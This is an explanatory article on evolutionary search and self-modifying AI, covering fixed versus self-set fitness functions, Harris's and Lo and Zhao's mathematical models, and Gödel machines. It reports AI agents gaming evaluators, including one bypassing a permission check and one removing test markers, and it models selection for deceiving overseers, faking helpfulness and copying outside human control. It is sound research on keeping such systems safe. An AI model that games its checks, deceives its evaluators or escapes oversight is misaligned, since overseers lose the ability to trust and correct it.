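# Evolving software that sets its own objectives: the risk of uncontrolled digital life and what fixed fitness criteria can prevent

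## What evolutionary search is and why its objective matters

Evolutionary search is a method of automatic design modeled on biological evolution. A computer makes varied copies of candidate programs or designs, scores them, keeps some, and repeats the process with those. The fitness function is the rule that determines how many descendants a candidate gets, and the evaluator is the test, benchmark, model or person that applies the rule. Usually an engineer writes the fitness function before the search starts, and the search cannot change it.

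Two departures from that arrangement have drawn attention as AI systems have taken over more of the work of writing software. In one, the search can change its own fitness function. In the other, nobody has written a fitness function, and programs copy themselves and either persist or die out. Some biologists and AI researchers fear that software evolving in either way could escape human control. A common answer is that a fixed fitness function prevents this, but whether it does depends a good deal on what stays fixed.

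### Selection with a score

The standard small example uses strings of zeros and ones, with fitness equal to the number of ones. Researchers call the problem OneMax. It is the best-studied benchmark in its branch of the field, according to *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019), and has the nickname "drosophila" after the geneticists' fruit fly. One of the simplest algorithms for it keeps a single parent and makes a single child at a time:

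1. Start with a random string of n bits.
2. Copy the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n.
3. Count the ones in the copy. If it has at least as many as the parent, it takes the parent's place; if not, discard it.
4. Go back to step 2.

The eight-bit string 01001010 has three ones. If the first copy flips the third bit and becomes 01101010, it has four ones, so it replaces its parent. If the next copy loses a one and becomes 00101010, the algorithm discards it. Copying the string is replication. Inheritance means that a child keeps every bit that did not flip, including the ones its ancestors gained. The algorithm selects by counting ones. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024) describes evolutionary algorithms the same way, as random variation followed by a rule that accepts improvements and rejects worsenings.

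This simple procedure is surprisingly effective. If k of the n bits are still zero, the chance that a copy flips exactly one of them and no other bit is k × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. Each round therefore reduces the number of zeros by at least a fraction 1/(en) on average. The multiplicative drift theorem, which Kötzing presents, then implies that the search takes at most en(1 + ln n) rounds in expectation. For 100 bits that is about 1,520 rounds, although there are roughly 10^30 strings of that length. Most of the rounds come near the end, when few zeros remain and a random flip rarely hits one.

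No string in this search can affect how the algorithm counts ones. Once every bit in a string is a one, no copy can score higher, and running the algorithm longer produces nothing new.

### Selection without a score

Selection can happen without the counting step if each string is a program that copies itself into free memory, the copying sometimes introduces mistakes, and memory runs short. Nobody ranks the programs, but variants that copy themselves faster, or survive longer before being overwritten, will fill the available space. A program that copies itself, varies and competes for computing resources is a digital organism. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe digital worlds where "the only goals are to survive and replicate"; Tierra and Avida are the best-known systems built on self-copying programs. In these worlds, the environment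 determines which programs succeed. Other programs are a large part of that environment, so a change in the population can change what succeeds next.

Evolutionary algorithms with a set goal resemble breeding more than natural selection. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* notes that evolutionary robotics models artificial selection, not natural selection. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels applied this distinction to AI in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, reproducing with inherited variation under selection. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, where whatever survives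 and copies itself becomes common without anyone choosing it.

The breeder scenario combines control over selection with control over reproduction, but a system can have one without the other. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots into four types, according to whether people take part in selection and whether they take part in reproduction. In one type, people choose the parents, but the robots build their offspring unaided. A laboratory could likewise control its scoring rule and still lose track of where copies come from.

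Open-ended search is any search meant to keep producing new and different results instead of stopping at one best answer, as OneMax does. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it as search whose output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that an observer who stops learning today will always meet later output that is harder to predict, and learnable means that an observer who studies more of the history predicts better. White noise on a television screen does not qualify, because watching more of it teaches the observer nothing. An open-ended search need not involve self-copying programs, and people can run one in a laboratory with every copy under their control.

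### Four things a search may change

OneMax changes its strings and nothing else. Recent AI systems go further, and it helps to separate what each of them leaves alone.

Evolutionary search is ordinarily a search over candidate solutions. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which *VeriEvolve* (2026) lists in its survey of the area, use language models to write program variants and an automatic test to score them.

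A search may also change how it makes variants, for example by adjusting the flip rate in OneMax. *FreeEvolve* (2026) gives an AI coding agent much more control. The agent decides which candidate to edit, which tests to run and when to stop, and no outer program fixes the schedule. The test results still come from an environment that the agent does not write.

The agent that makes the variants may also be self-modifying, meaning that it can rewrite the code, tools or instructions it works by. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that edits its own code. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) point out that this system and its close successors all keep the evaluation criterion fixed, outside the self-improvement loop. Their own system allows the evaluator to change too.

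Changing the evaluator differs in kind from the other changes because it removes the means of telling whether anything has improved. If an agent finds a new way of making bit strings, however strange, one can still count the ones before and after. But if a mutation could alter the counting rule, and one mutant rule awarded 100 points to every string, the population would reach the top score at once with no more ones than before. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what it measures. The Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses this problem by erasing every score that depended on the old evaluator whenever a new one replaces it, because Iacob and colleagues regard the old and new scores as evidence about different things.

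A system that changes its evaluator needs a way to decide when to accept a new one. If the new evaluator judges itself, the mutant rule described above wins. Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods, freeze one evaluator during each, and replace it only if a challenger does better on a held-out set of human or objective labels. According to *VeriEvolve*, other recent systems with changing evaluators likewise check them against a benchmark, a formal proof checker, known answers or human judgment. These systems still depend on a fixed criterion, but they apply it to the evaluators rather than directly to the solutions being scored.

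Under a stricter usage, they therefore do not set their own objectives. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes four regimes of self-modification by depth and reserves the deepest for systems that revise the criterion by which they select changes. A system does not reach that regime merely because its designers adjust its reward function, or because the function is adjusted under a higher criterion that stays fixed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does not reach it either, at least when the held-out labels alone determine which evaluator is selected.

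### The argument for losing control

J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, raised this worry early. In a text issued by the laboratory as a report in 1990 and published in *Artificial Life* the next year, Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and to evolve into something other than their initial form. They reasoned that culture, which passes on what people learn, changes faster than biological evolution, which passes on genes but not what an animal learns. The body of an artificial organism with a computer-readable genome would change by the faster process, because a designer could foresee the effect of a change and write it directly into the offspring.

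At first, humans would design the organisms for commercial reasons, much as car makers revise their blueprints. Later, Farmer and Belin wrote, "the products of our technology" could take control of the genome, which would make them "self-modifying, autonomous tools". People would shape the organisms' form and innate drives at the outset, but would have no guarantee of being able to do so later. In the essay's most frightening case, governments that had built self-reproducing war machines might later agree to dismantle them and find that they could not, because the machines were "literally out of our control".

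Farmer and Belin wanted people to steer artificial life early rather than stop the work, because they thought economic incentives made it unavoidable and that it might turn out to be humanity's most beautiful creation. They had little evidence to go on. The computer viruses of their day evolved only through human programmers, and random changes to a virus almost always broke it, as they acknowledged. The essay also conflates control over how descendants are designed with control over which descendants survive. It is fairly easy to argue that people will lose control over design, as they already have with software agents that edit their own code, but harder to argue that they will lose control over survival.

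Later writers have supplied more of the steps. As premises, the argument runs:

1. AI systems produce copies, with or without human help.
2. The copies vary, and their own copies inherit the variations.
3. People no longer set the criterion of selection, so the variants that become common are those that persist and copy themselves.
4. Traits that resist human control help a variant to persist and copy itself.

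Over enough generations, systems that resist control would therefore become the most common, even if nobody designed them to resist and they have no intentions.

Premises 1 and 2 are already loosely true. Lo and Zhao (2026) observe in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI models replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training and compete for computing resources. But a company that deploys a model acts as a breeder. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a more demanding checklist for deciding when a deployed system contains a working evolutionary loop. The system must be able to create new instances autonomously, which a chatbot that a company retrains twice a year cannot do. Its prompts, memories, tools or code must persist into later versions, and it must have some mechanism for changing them. It must also face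 selection pressure, whether from benchmarks, market performance or survival, and have access to an environment, for example through web browsers or cloud accounts.

Premise 4 is less certain than it seems. A program that evades deletion will leave more copies than an otherwise identical one that does not, but in Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, selection can favour AI systems that help people at some cost to their own copying, provided that people preferentially restore the helpful ones after a shared failure such as an outage. This advantage shrinks as the systems learn to restore themselves, and it disappears past a certain level of autonomy. Resisting deletion is therefore a much more reliable advantage once software no longer depends on people to restore it.

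The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which the usual reply disputes. If a fixed fitness function determines which programs run, people still set the criterion of selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors. People have no say in the designs, but they decide how much computing each successor gets. This is in effect the handover that Farmer and Belin foresaw, except that people still control selection. Harris provisionally concludes that putting an upper limit on fitness and basing it on objective criteria may help keep such systems aligned with human interests.

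The reply is sound if, as it assumes, programs can reproduce only through the evaluator. But a fitness function cannot control a copy running on a machine that the program's owners do not know about. Müller and his co-authors therefore want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be central, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. How close anyone is to needing such measures is disputed. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) responds to a critic who thinks they overstate how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is.

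A fixed criterion can also favour the wrong traits, so premise 4 may come true while premise 3 stays false. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish an evaluator that drifts from one that is fixed but biased. They describe a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, scores highly because the fixed evaluator measures only task completion, and stores the trick as a skill for later versions to reuse. Harsher scoring may not fix this. Lo and Zhao find that strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can make appearing compliant or evading control more advantageous than complying. Breeders of AI can also test only behaviour, which Müller and colleagues argue limits their chances of catching rare but catastrophic failures.

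### Two senses of "constrain"

People who say that a fixed criterion constrains evolving software may mean that it keeps the software controllable, or that it stops the software from improving beyond some point. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the other.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a fixed reward gives an observer some basis for prediction, since behaviour that earns a high reward is more likely than behaviour that earns a low one. Open-ended systems lack this basis. Even with a fixed reward, though, the prediction can be a poor guide to what the designer will get. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt indefinitely, which satisfies its fixed objective without cleaning the floor.

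OneMax is the extreme case of a fixed criterion limiting improvement, because no further gain is possible once every bit is a one. Iacob and colleagues see milder versions of this limit in practice. Benchmarks saturate or give slow and uninformative feedback, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no direct benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues point to biological evolution, which led to human beings even though its only standing criterion, survival and reproduction, does not include intelligence. This single case shows that a search without a target can produce intelligent beings, but not that a search with a target could never have done so.

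The two senses are connected through developers' decisions. If fixed criteria limit improvement, developers who want further gains have a reason to loosen the criterion that the reply to premise 3 depends on. Otherwise, they would lose nothing by keeping it fixed, and the reply would be easy to put into practice.

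## Mathematical models: what a bounded fitness function guarantees

Harris suggests that an upper limit on fitness may help keep self-designing AI systems aligned. This suggestion rests on theorems that hold only under certain conditions. The theorems adapt mathematics that biologists developed for a simpler question, whether selection must make a population fitter over time. Selection need not do so, even when the fitness function stays fixed, and the reason applies to software as well as to animals.

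### Selection and transmission

Biologists can track the average of any trait across generations with the Price equation. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it from definitions and arithmetic alone. Parent i makes up a share q_i of the population and has a trait value z_i. If its offspring make up a share q_i′ of the next generation, its relative fitness w_i is q_i′/q_i, the factor by which its share has changed. Shares add up to one in each generation, so relative fitness averages one across the population. Offspring may differ from their parent, so their average trait value is written as z_i + Δz_i.

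The average trait in the next generation is then the sum of q_i w_i (z_i + Δz_i) over all parents. Subtracting the parents' own average, the sum of q_i z_i, leaves two pieces. One is the average of w times z minus the average of z, which is the covariance of w and z because w averages one. The other is the average of w times Δz. Writing E for an average over parents, this gives

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

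The covariance is the effect of selection, which raises the average if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The remaining term is the effect of transmission, meaning any systematic difference between offspring and their parents. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and cannot be used by itself to make predictions. It holds for every population, and a forecast needs further assumptions about who reproduces and what the offspring are like.

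The trait can be fitness itself. If f is the number of descendants a program leaves and f̄ is the population's average, relative fitness is f/f̄, and the selection term becomes Var(f)/f̄. Variance is never negative, and without mutation there is no transmission term, so average fitness can only rise or stay level. This result is known as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Average fitness stops rising when every program has the highest fitness present at the start, because selection alone creates no new variants.

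Mutation removes the guarantee, because average fitness can then fall even under a fixed criterion. Suppose half the programs in a population leave one descendant each and half leave three. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection adds 0.5 to the average. With perfect copying, three quarters of the next generation would have fitness 3, and the average would be 2.5. But if mutations slightly damage the descendants of the fitter programs, so that their fitness is 2 instead of 3, the transmission term is 3/4 × (−1), or −0.75. Selection still adds 0.5, so the average falls from 2 to 1.75.

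Over many generations, the same effect can make a population settle somewhere other than the highest peak. Harris gives a formula for the growth of a population that sits on a bell-shaped fitness peak and mutates in random directions. In an example with two traits, one peak has height 2 and is as wide as a typical mutation, and the other has height 1 and is ten times as wide. The population on the tall peak multiplies by about 0.76 each generation, because most offspring land well below the top. The population on the low peak multiplies by about 0.90, so it eventually outnumbers the other. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

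### A tree of programs

Software that designs its own successors meets Fisher's conditions even less closely. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system's successor may have little in common with its parent. The number of possible programs is also effectively infinite, since the number that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore replaces the landscape of peaks with a tree. The starting program is the root, each program branches into the successors it might design, and no path leads back to an earlier program.

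Q is a table giving the probability that a program, if it returns a successor, returns any particular one. Nobody controls Q, because each program's code determines what it proposes. People do control a program's fitness f, which is the amount of computing they allocate to its descendants. The abundances in the next generation come from multiplying each program's abundance by its fitness and dividing the result among its possible successors according to Q. If the root has abundance 1 and fitness 2, and proposes one successor with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, their abundances in the next generation are 1.4 and 0.6.

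This set-up does not guarantee that fitness will rise. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program can design only one successor. The population has to follow that line, and if each successor is worse than the last, average fitness can fall to zero. People can withhold computing from a bad successor, but that does not make its parent design a better one.

Immediate fitness is therefore a poor guide to which programs will have descendants in the long run. Suppose that program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After ten, A's line still has size 3 and B's has size 512. Which line prevails depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of everything descended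 from a program. It is the geometric mean over time of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. In the example, it is 1 for A and 2 for B.

A lineage exponent can easily fall from parent to child but can never rise, because whatever a child's line achieves already counts towards the parent's. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the steps halve in size with each generation. The root has fitness 1 and a lineage exponent of 2. Its better child has fitness 1.5 and the same exponent, but the worse child has fitness 0.5 and an exponent of 1, and no later run of good designs can make up the difference. Any line that includes even one less fit successor eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Selection in this model acts on the ability to produce good designers, which a program's score on its current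 task measures only indirectly.

### Locked copies

Harris looks for conditions under which fitness must nevertheless rise. One mild condition is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Let f* be the least upper bound on the fitness of all programs that can ever arise from the root. Under this condition, the geometric mean of average fitness over time eventually stays at or above η × f*, to within an arbitrarily small amount. With η = 0.1 and f* = 10, that floor is only 1, which is a weak guarantee, and average fitness can still oscillate forever.

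The stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies of itself. Harris proves that if locking holds and f* is finite, average fitness converges to f*, and the share of the population whose fitness lies below f* by any given margin shrinks to zero.

To see how the proof works, suppose f* is 10 and η is 0.1, and call a locked copy good if its fitness is above 9.5. Some reachable program must have fitness above 9.5, or the upper limit would be lower than 10. If its fitness is 9.8, its locked copies multiply by 9.8 in every generation. Programs with fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. An unlocked program with fitness above 9.5 may have fitness as high as 10, but at least a tenth of its descendants are good locked copies, so it adds at most 9 programs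 to the rest of the population. The good copies therefore outgrow everything else by a factor of at least 9.8/9.5 per generation, which compounds to about 22 over a hundred generations. The same argument works for any threshold between 9 and 10, so average fitness must approach 10.

The "highest reachable" fitness is only the highest among the programs that this root and its descendants can design. If every successor is worse than its parent, the highest reachable fitness is that of the root, and the population ends up as copies of the root. Locking preserves improvements but does not produce them. The OneMax algorithm described earlier similarly keeps the parent string until a copy does at least as well. The operator of a self-designing system could probably satisfy the condition from outside by saving a frozen version of each program and continuing to run it.

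The locked copies' share of the population also tends to one, so eventually almost every running program is one that no longer redesigns itself. One of Harris's examples shows that this need not stop improvement, as critics of fixed criteria worry it would. In the example, a single unlocked line of programs has fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. The locked copies that make up nearly all of the population are, over time, copies of later and fitter members of that line.

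In the same example, suppose the nth program in the line has skill n, on some scale of real ability, and people allot it computing in proportion to n/(n + 1). Fitness then never exceeds 1, however high skill rises. A bound on fitness therefore limits the reward for being better without limiting how good a program can become. The pressure to improve does weaken as skill rises. A program with skill 101 has only about 0.01 percent more fitness than one with skill 100, so its copies would need about 7,000 generations to double their numbers relative to the other's.

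A fitness function can be bounded without being fixed. A test marked from 0 to 100 is bounded even if somebody rewrites the questions every week. Harris's convergence theorem requires the function to be both bounded and largely fixed, because a locked copy must, by definition, have the same fitness in every later generation. If people raise the standard or the evaluator drifts, a program that once scored best may later score badly, and keeping its locked copies would no longer preserve a high score. The theorem therefore does not cover systems with changing evaluators, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

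### Unbounded fitness and catastrophes

Without an upper limit on fitness, locking no longer clears out bad programs. Harris constructs a line of programs whose fitness grows extremely fast. A fraction η of each program's descendants are locked copies, a small fraction are the next, far fitter program, and the rest are failures with fitness zero. If both fractions are a tenth, failures make up almost 80 percent of the population in every late generation. They leave no descendants, but the newest program is so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring, most of them failures, far outnumber the older locked copies. Average fitness still goes to infinity because a tenth of the population has enormous fitness, so the average alone would not reveal the failures.

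Harris proves that with locking and unlimited fitness, the population's average fitness must repeatedly reach arbitrarily high values, but leaves open whether it can also keep returning to low ones.

The bounded case is better, but high fitness is useful to people only to the extent that it correlates with benefit. Harris treats a program's benefit to people as uncertain even when its fitness is known, and writes μ(f) for the average benefit from programs of fitness f. If μ is bounded and continuous, the population's expected benefit converges to μ(f*), but this limit need not be positive. If the highest-scoring programs do more harm than good on average, μ(f*) is negative and selection reliably leads to harm.

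Even when bad programs are rare, one of them could do enough harm to outweigh the benefits of the rest. Suppose one program in a million is bad. If each bad program can do at most 1,000 units of harm, they reduce the expected benefit by at most 0.001 units per program, and this loss shrinks as they become rarer. If the harm has no limit, as when one program could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the expected benefit can remain minus infinity however rare bad programs become. The convergence theorem allows their share to approach zero without reaching it. It also sets no limit on how many generations this takes, and bad programs can harm people in the meantime.

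A bound on fitness therefore helps with the ordinary failures of evolutionary search, in which poor designs crowd out better ones. Protecting against rare catastrophes requires a different safeguard that limits the damage a program can do before anyone has scored it.

### When deception pays

Harris then extends the model to cover programs that can fool the people who allocate computing. Each program has a capability and a deception strategy, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes. Capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors.

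Suppose that capability can add up to 3 to fitness and deceiving the evaluators up to 2. The highest reachable fitness is then 5, which requires both at their maximum. With locking, average fitness converges to 5, so average capability must converge to 3 and average deception to 2. An honest program with full capability has fitness 3. If it starts out as common as a fully deceptive program with the same capability, it is only about 0.6 percent as common after ten generations, since (3/5)^10 is about 0.006. A fully deceptive program with half the capability has fitness 3.5, which is still higher than the honest program's.

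The fitness function in this example is bounded, fixed, and completely under human control, yet selection maximizes deception. The bound only limits how much deception can increase fitness.

The result depends on independence. If each unit of fitness that a program gained by deception reduced its capability by two units, perhaps because deceiving people took up computing it needed for its work, the honest program with fitness 3 would be the fittest and selection would favour it. Whether deception reduces capability in this way is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle. Harris's assumption seems reasonable when evaluators have little time to check, but not when they check so thoroughly that faking good work is harder than doing it.

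Harris proposes removing human judgment from the choice of which programs reproduce. If a program's score comes from its performance on a well-defined computational task, impressing people does not raise it, and programs are no longer selected specifically for that skill. This may remove the human evaluator as a target for manipulation, but Harris concedes that programs could still exploit the evaluation by finding ways to score well that defeat the task's purpose.

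How much this concession matters depends on how well the test measures what people want. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models that reproduce according to an automatic test. Each model has a set of "beliefs", each with one number for its effect on the test score and another for its real value to the world. Beliefs that raise the score but do harm are called "deceptive", although the simulation includes no human judge and the models have no intentions.

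When the two numbers were uncorrelated, on average 25 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the outset, and selection raised that to about 35 percent. When the numbers matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. The average final test score was between 0.39 and 0.43 across this whole range, so the scores alone gave almost no way to tell a perfect test from a useless one.

In further runs, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups, one of which contained beliefs that scored well but were harmful. When that group supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, about 32 percent of the final population was deceptive. Part of that increase may come from the counting method, which classed any harmful belief with a positive score as deceptive, whichever group it came from. The average real value of the final population fell to about zero once the harmful group supplied 30 percent of the beliefs.

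Eicher's results are compatible with Harris's narrow claim, but they suggest that automated scoring helps less than one might hope. They also count against a fixed criterion. In Eicher's simulations, deception fell significantly without loss of test performance only when the population mutated, the evaluator improved over time, and the questions changed. Harris's locked copies require a standard that stays the same. A developer who follows both would have to change the test often enough to catch exploits, and accept that the convergence theorem no longer applies in the meantime.

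### Faster search and the wrong target

Harris's theorems describe where a population ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of natural selection with that of two processes in which programs improve themselves. Lo and Zhao use a much smaller model than Harris's, which lets them calculate more.

Each individual chooses one of two actions. In every generation the environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone, and only individuals whose action suits that state reproduce. The first action succeeds with probability p. A lineage that always chooses the action more likely to succeed dies out the first time the other state occurs. A lineage's long-run size depends on its expected logarithmic growth, which is highest when a share p of its members take the first action and the rest take the second.

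A lineage in which the share is x instead of p grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret and show that it equals

p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x))

This expression is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the environment's probability distribution and the lineage's. It is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.6 and x = 0.4 it is about 0.081, so the lineage typically falls behind an optimal one by about 8 percent per generation. Close to the optimum, regret grows with the square of the gap between x and p, so halving the gap cuts regret by about three quarters.

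Lo and Zhao then suppose that a change in the environment moves the best share from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already follows the new best behaviour, while the others follow the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, no individual changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, the others also close a tenth of the remaining gap to the new behaviour in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, before they learn, they generate variants of their behaviour, each closing a random fraction of the gap up to one half, and keep the one that an external evaluator judges best.

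Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulated histories. The table gives the average number of generations until regret fell to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Regret depends on the square of the gap, so reducing regret to 1 percent means reducing the gap to a tenth. The Lamarckian figure is 22 because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1.

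The difference between 145 generations for Darwinian evolution and 22 for Lamarckian evolution depends on the starting frequency of the best lineage and the speed of learning. Most of the 145 generations pass while a lineage that starts at one in 10,000 becomes common. Regret takes 125 generations to fall to 10 percent of its initial value, then only 20 more to reach 1 percent. The long-run rates at which regret declines are fairly close, at 0.16 per generation for Darwinian and 0.21 for Lamarckian evolution. If individuals close only a hundredth of the gap in each generation, the Lamarckian process takes 223 generations, which makes it slower than the Darwinian one. The advantage of agent-directed search is more robust, with a long-run rate of 0.82 from a single variant. Extra variants help less and less because no variant can close more than half the gap, and reaching 1 percent still takes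 about 3.7 generations with twenty of them.

Lo and Zhao's last theorem drops the assumption behind these results, that the evaluator correctly judges which direction is better. The best share is still 0.6 and behaviour still starts at 0.4. If the evaluator picks the variant closest to 0.5 and learning also moves towards 0.5, behaviour converges to 0.5. True regret falls from about 0.081 to about 0.020 and stays there, however many variants the agents try. Regret measured against the evaluator's own target falls to zero as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, so the error can't be detected from the scores, and more search only makes the population converge on the wrong target sooner.

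In this case the flawed evaluator still helps, since 0.5 is better than 0.4. But if its target had been 0.8, behaviour would have passed the true optimum and ended with a regret of about 0.105, worse than at the start, even as the measured score kept improving. Lo and Zhao give a practical example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

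The only correction in the model comes from the rare lineage that behaves correctly. It has more offspring in the real environment, however the evaluator rates that behavior, so it eventually takes over. But the misled lineage has learned to get nearly everything right, so the correct lineage's advantage is only the remaining regret of 0.020 per generation. Starting at one in 10,000, it would need roughly 450 generations to become as numerous as the misled lineage, compared with about 115 if the misled lineage had never learned anything.

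This correction is also of limited use to people. It works because reproduction depends on real outcomes, while the evaluator guides only search and learning. In a breeding programme, where the evaluator's score also decides which programs reproduce, the correct lineage does not have this advantage. The "true optimum" in Lo and Zhao's model is also the behaviour that leaves the most descendants, and natural selection restores it whether or not people want it.

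### What the models hold fixed

In Harris's model and in Lo and Zhao's, the evolving programs cannot change the fitness criterion or rewrite their own scores. Lo and Zhao's agents can choose how many variants to try, but the evaluator's target, the rate of learning and the reach of each variant stay the same from one generation to the next. Both models show what selection does under a given criterion, right or wrong, but not whether that criterion will stay in place.

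Control over f matters more to Harris's conclusion than the upper limit does. Harris notes that the mathematics works for any rule that allocates resources, whoever sets fitness. If programs could obtain computing power without permission, their actual fitness would be what people gave them plus what they took. It would still have an upper limit, because the world contains a finite amount of computing power. The convergence theorem would still apply if the other conditions held, but selection would now favour the programs that were best at getting computing power from both sources. If "taking computing power" replaces "deception" in the example with 3 and 2, selection drives that to its maximum as well. People could therefore lose control completely even if fitness is bounded, and no theorem about f can show that they will remain in charge of reproduction.

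The other large omission is strategy. Harris's programs do not communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or adjust their designs to what people or other programs are doing. Each program has a fixed fitness that does not depend on which other programs are present. If lineages competed, the fitness of a locked copy would depend on its rivals, and a rival could learn to exploit a program that never changes. The copy would then lose the constant fitness that the convergence theorem requires.

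Some of these reactions appear in the model of human–AI coevolution by Lo and Zhao, mentioned earlier, in which heavy penalties can backfire. People penalize any system they judge self-serving by denying it a fraction of its offspring, and they misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely helping people reduces a system's offspring by 10 percent. Faking helpfulness reduces them by 15 percent and copying itself outside human channels by 20 percent, but either one avoids the penalty. With these numbers, genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Under a lighter penalty, openly selfish systems grow faster. Under a heavier one, systems that fake helpfulness do, because genuinely helpful systems are still penalized when people misjudge them. At a penalty of 90 percent, genuinely helpful systems keep 82 percent of their potential offspring and those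 that fake it keep 85 percent.

The penalty in that example is constant and the growth of every type has an upper limit, as Harris recommends. The example differs in that the systems can get around the evaluator and the evaluator makes mistakes. Lo and Zhao also calculate the effect of ending the penalties while people help all systems alike. If helping people reduces a system's offspring by 5 percent and 50 AI generations fit into one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within one human generation.

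## Theory of systems that can rewrite their own goals

In the models above, no program can change the criterion used to judge it. A self-modifying agent might be able to, but theorists usually conclude that an agent that plans ahead would choose not to. An agent whose goal is to win at chess has a reason to keep that goal, because it would win fewer games if it pursued something else. This argument assumes foresight, which is limited in real agents and absent in evolution.

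### A machine that changes only with proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The program starts with two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world. A proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and the utility function, which is typically the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. The machine then runs as follows:

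1. The searcher generates a candidate rewrite and tries to prove a "target theorem" about it.
2. The target theorem states that switching to the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than continuing with the current program.
3. If the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.
4. If not, the search continues.

A system that keeps its current program also keeps searching for rewrites. A proof that switching now is better therefore implies that switching is better than waiting for any other rewrite the search would find later. Schmidhuber calls this result global optimality, and it holds if the axioms are consistent. The comparison also covers a rewrite's long-term effects, so if the rewrite would lead to a harmful change next year, that harm lowers its expected utility now.

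The machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If calculating utility takes up much of its time, it might prove that a simpler formula leads to the same choices faster, and adopt it. It could not adopt a formula that gives every outcome the highest score, because a machine that rated all outcomes equally would earn less of the reward that the old formula counts. The mutant counting rule described earlier, which awarded 100 points to every string, would fail this test.

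The machine optimizes a bad goal just as strictly as a good one. Schmidhuber notes that if endlessly repeating one action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, to repeat that action faster.

### Why proofs are rare

A proof about future reward needs axioms about how the environment responds. These are easy to write for chess, but nobody knows how to write useful ones for the people and websites a coding agent deals with. Schmidhuber replies that axioms can express uncertainty, and can assume only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. But the weaker the assumptions, the fewer rewrites the machine can prove useful.

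Even with unlimited time, the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help, because it cannot prove that they would. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people could not do much in such cases either. However, people often adopt improvements without proof because they did well in tests.

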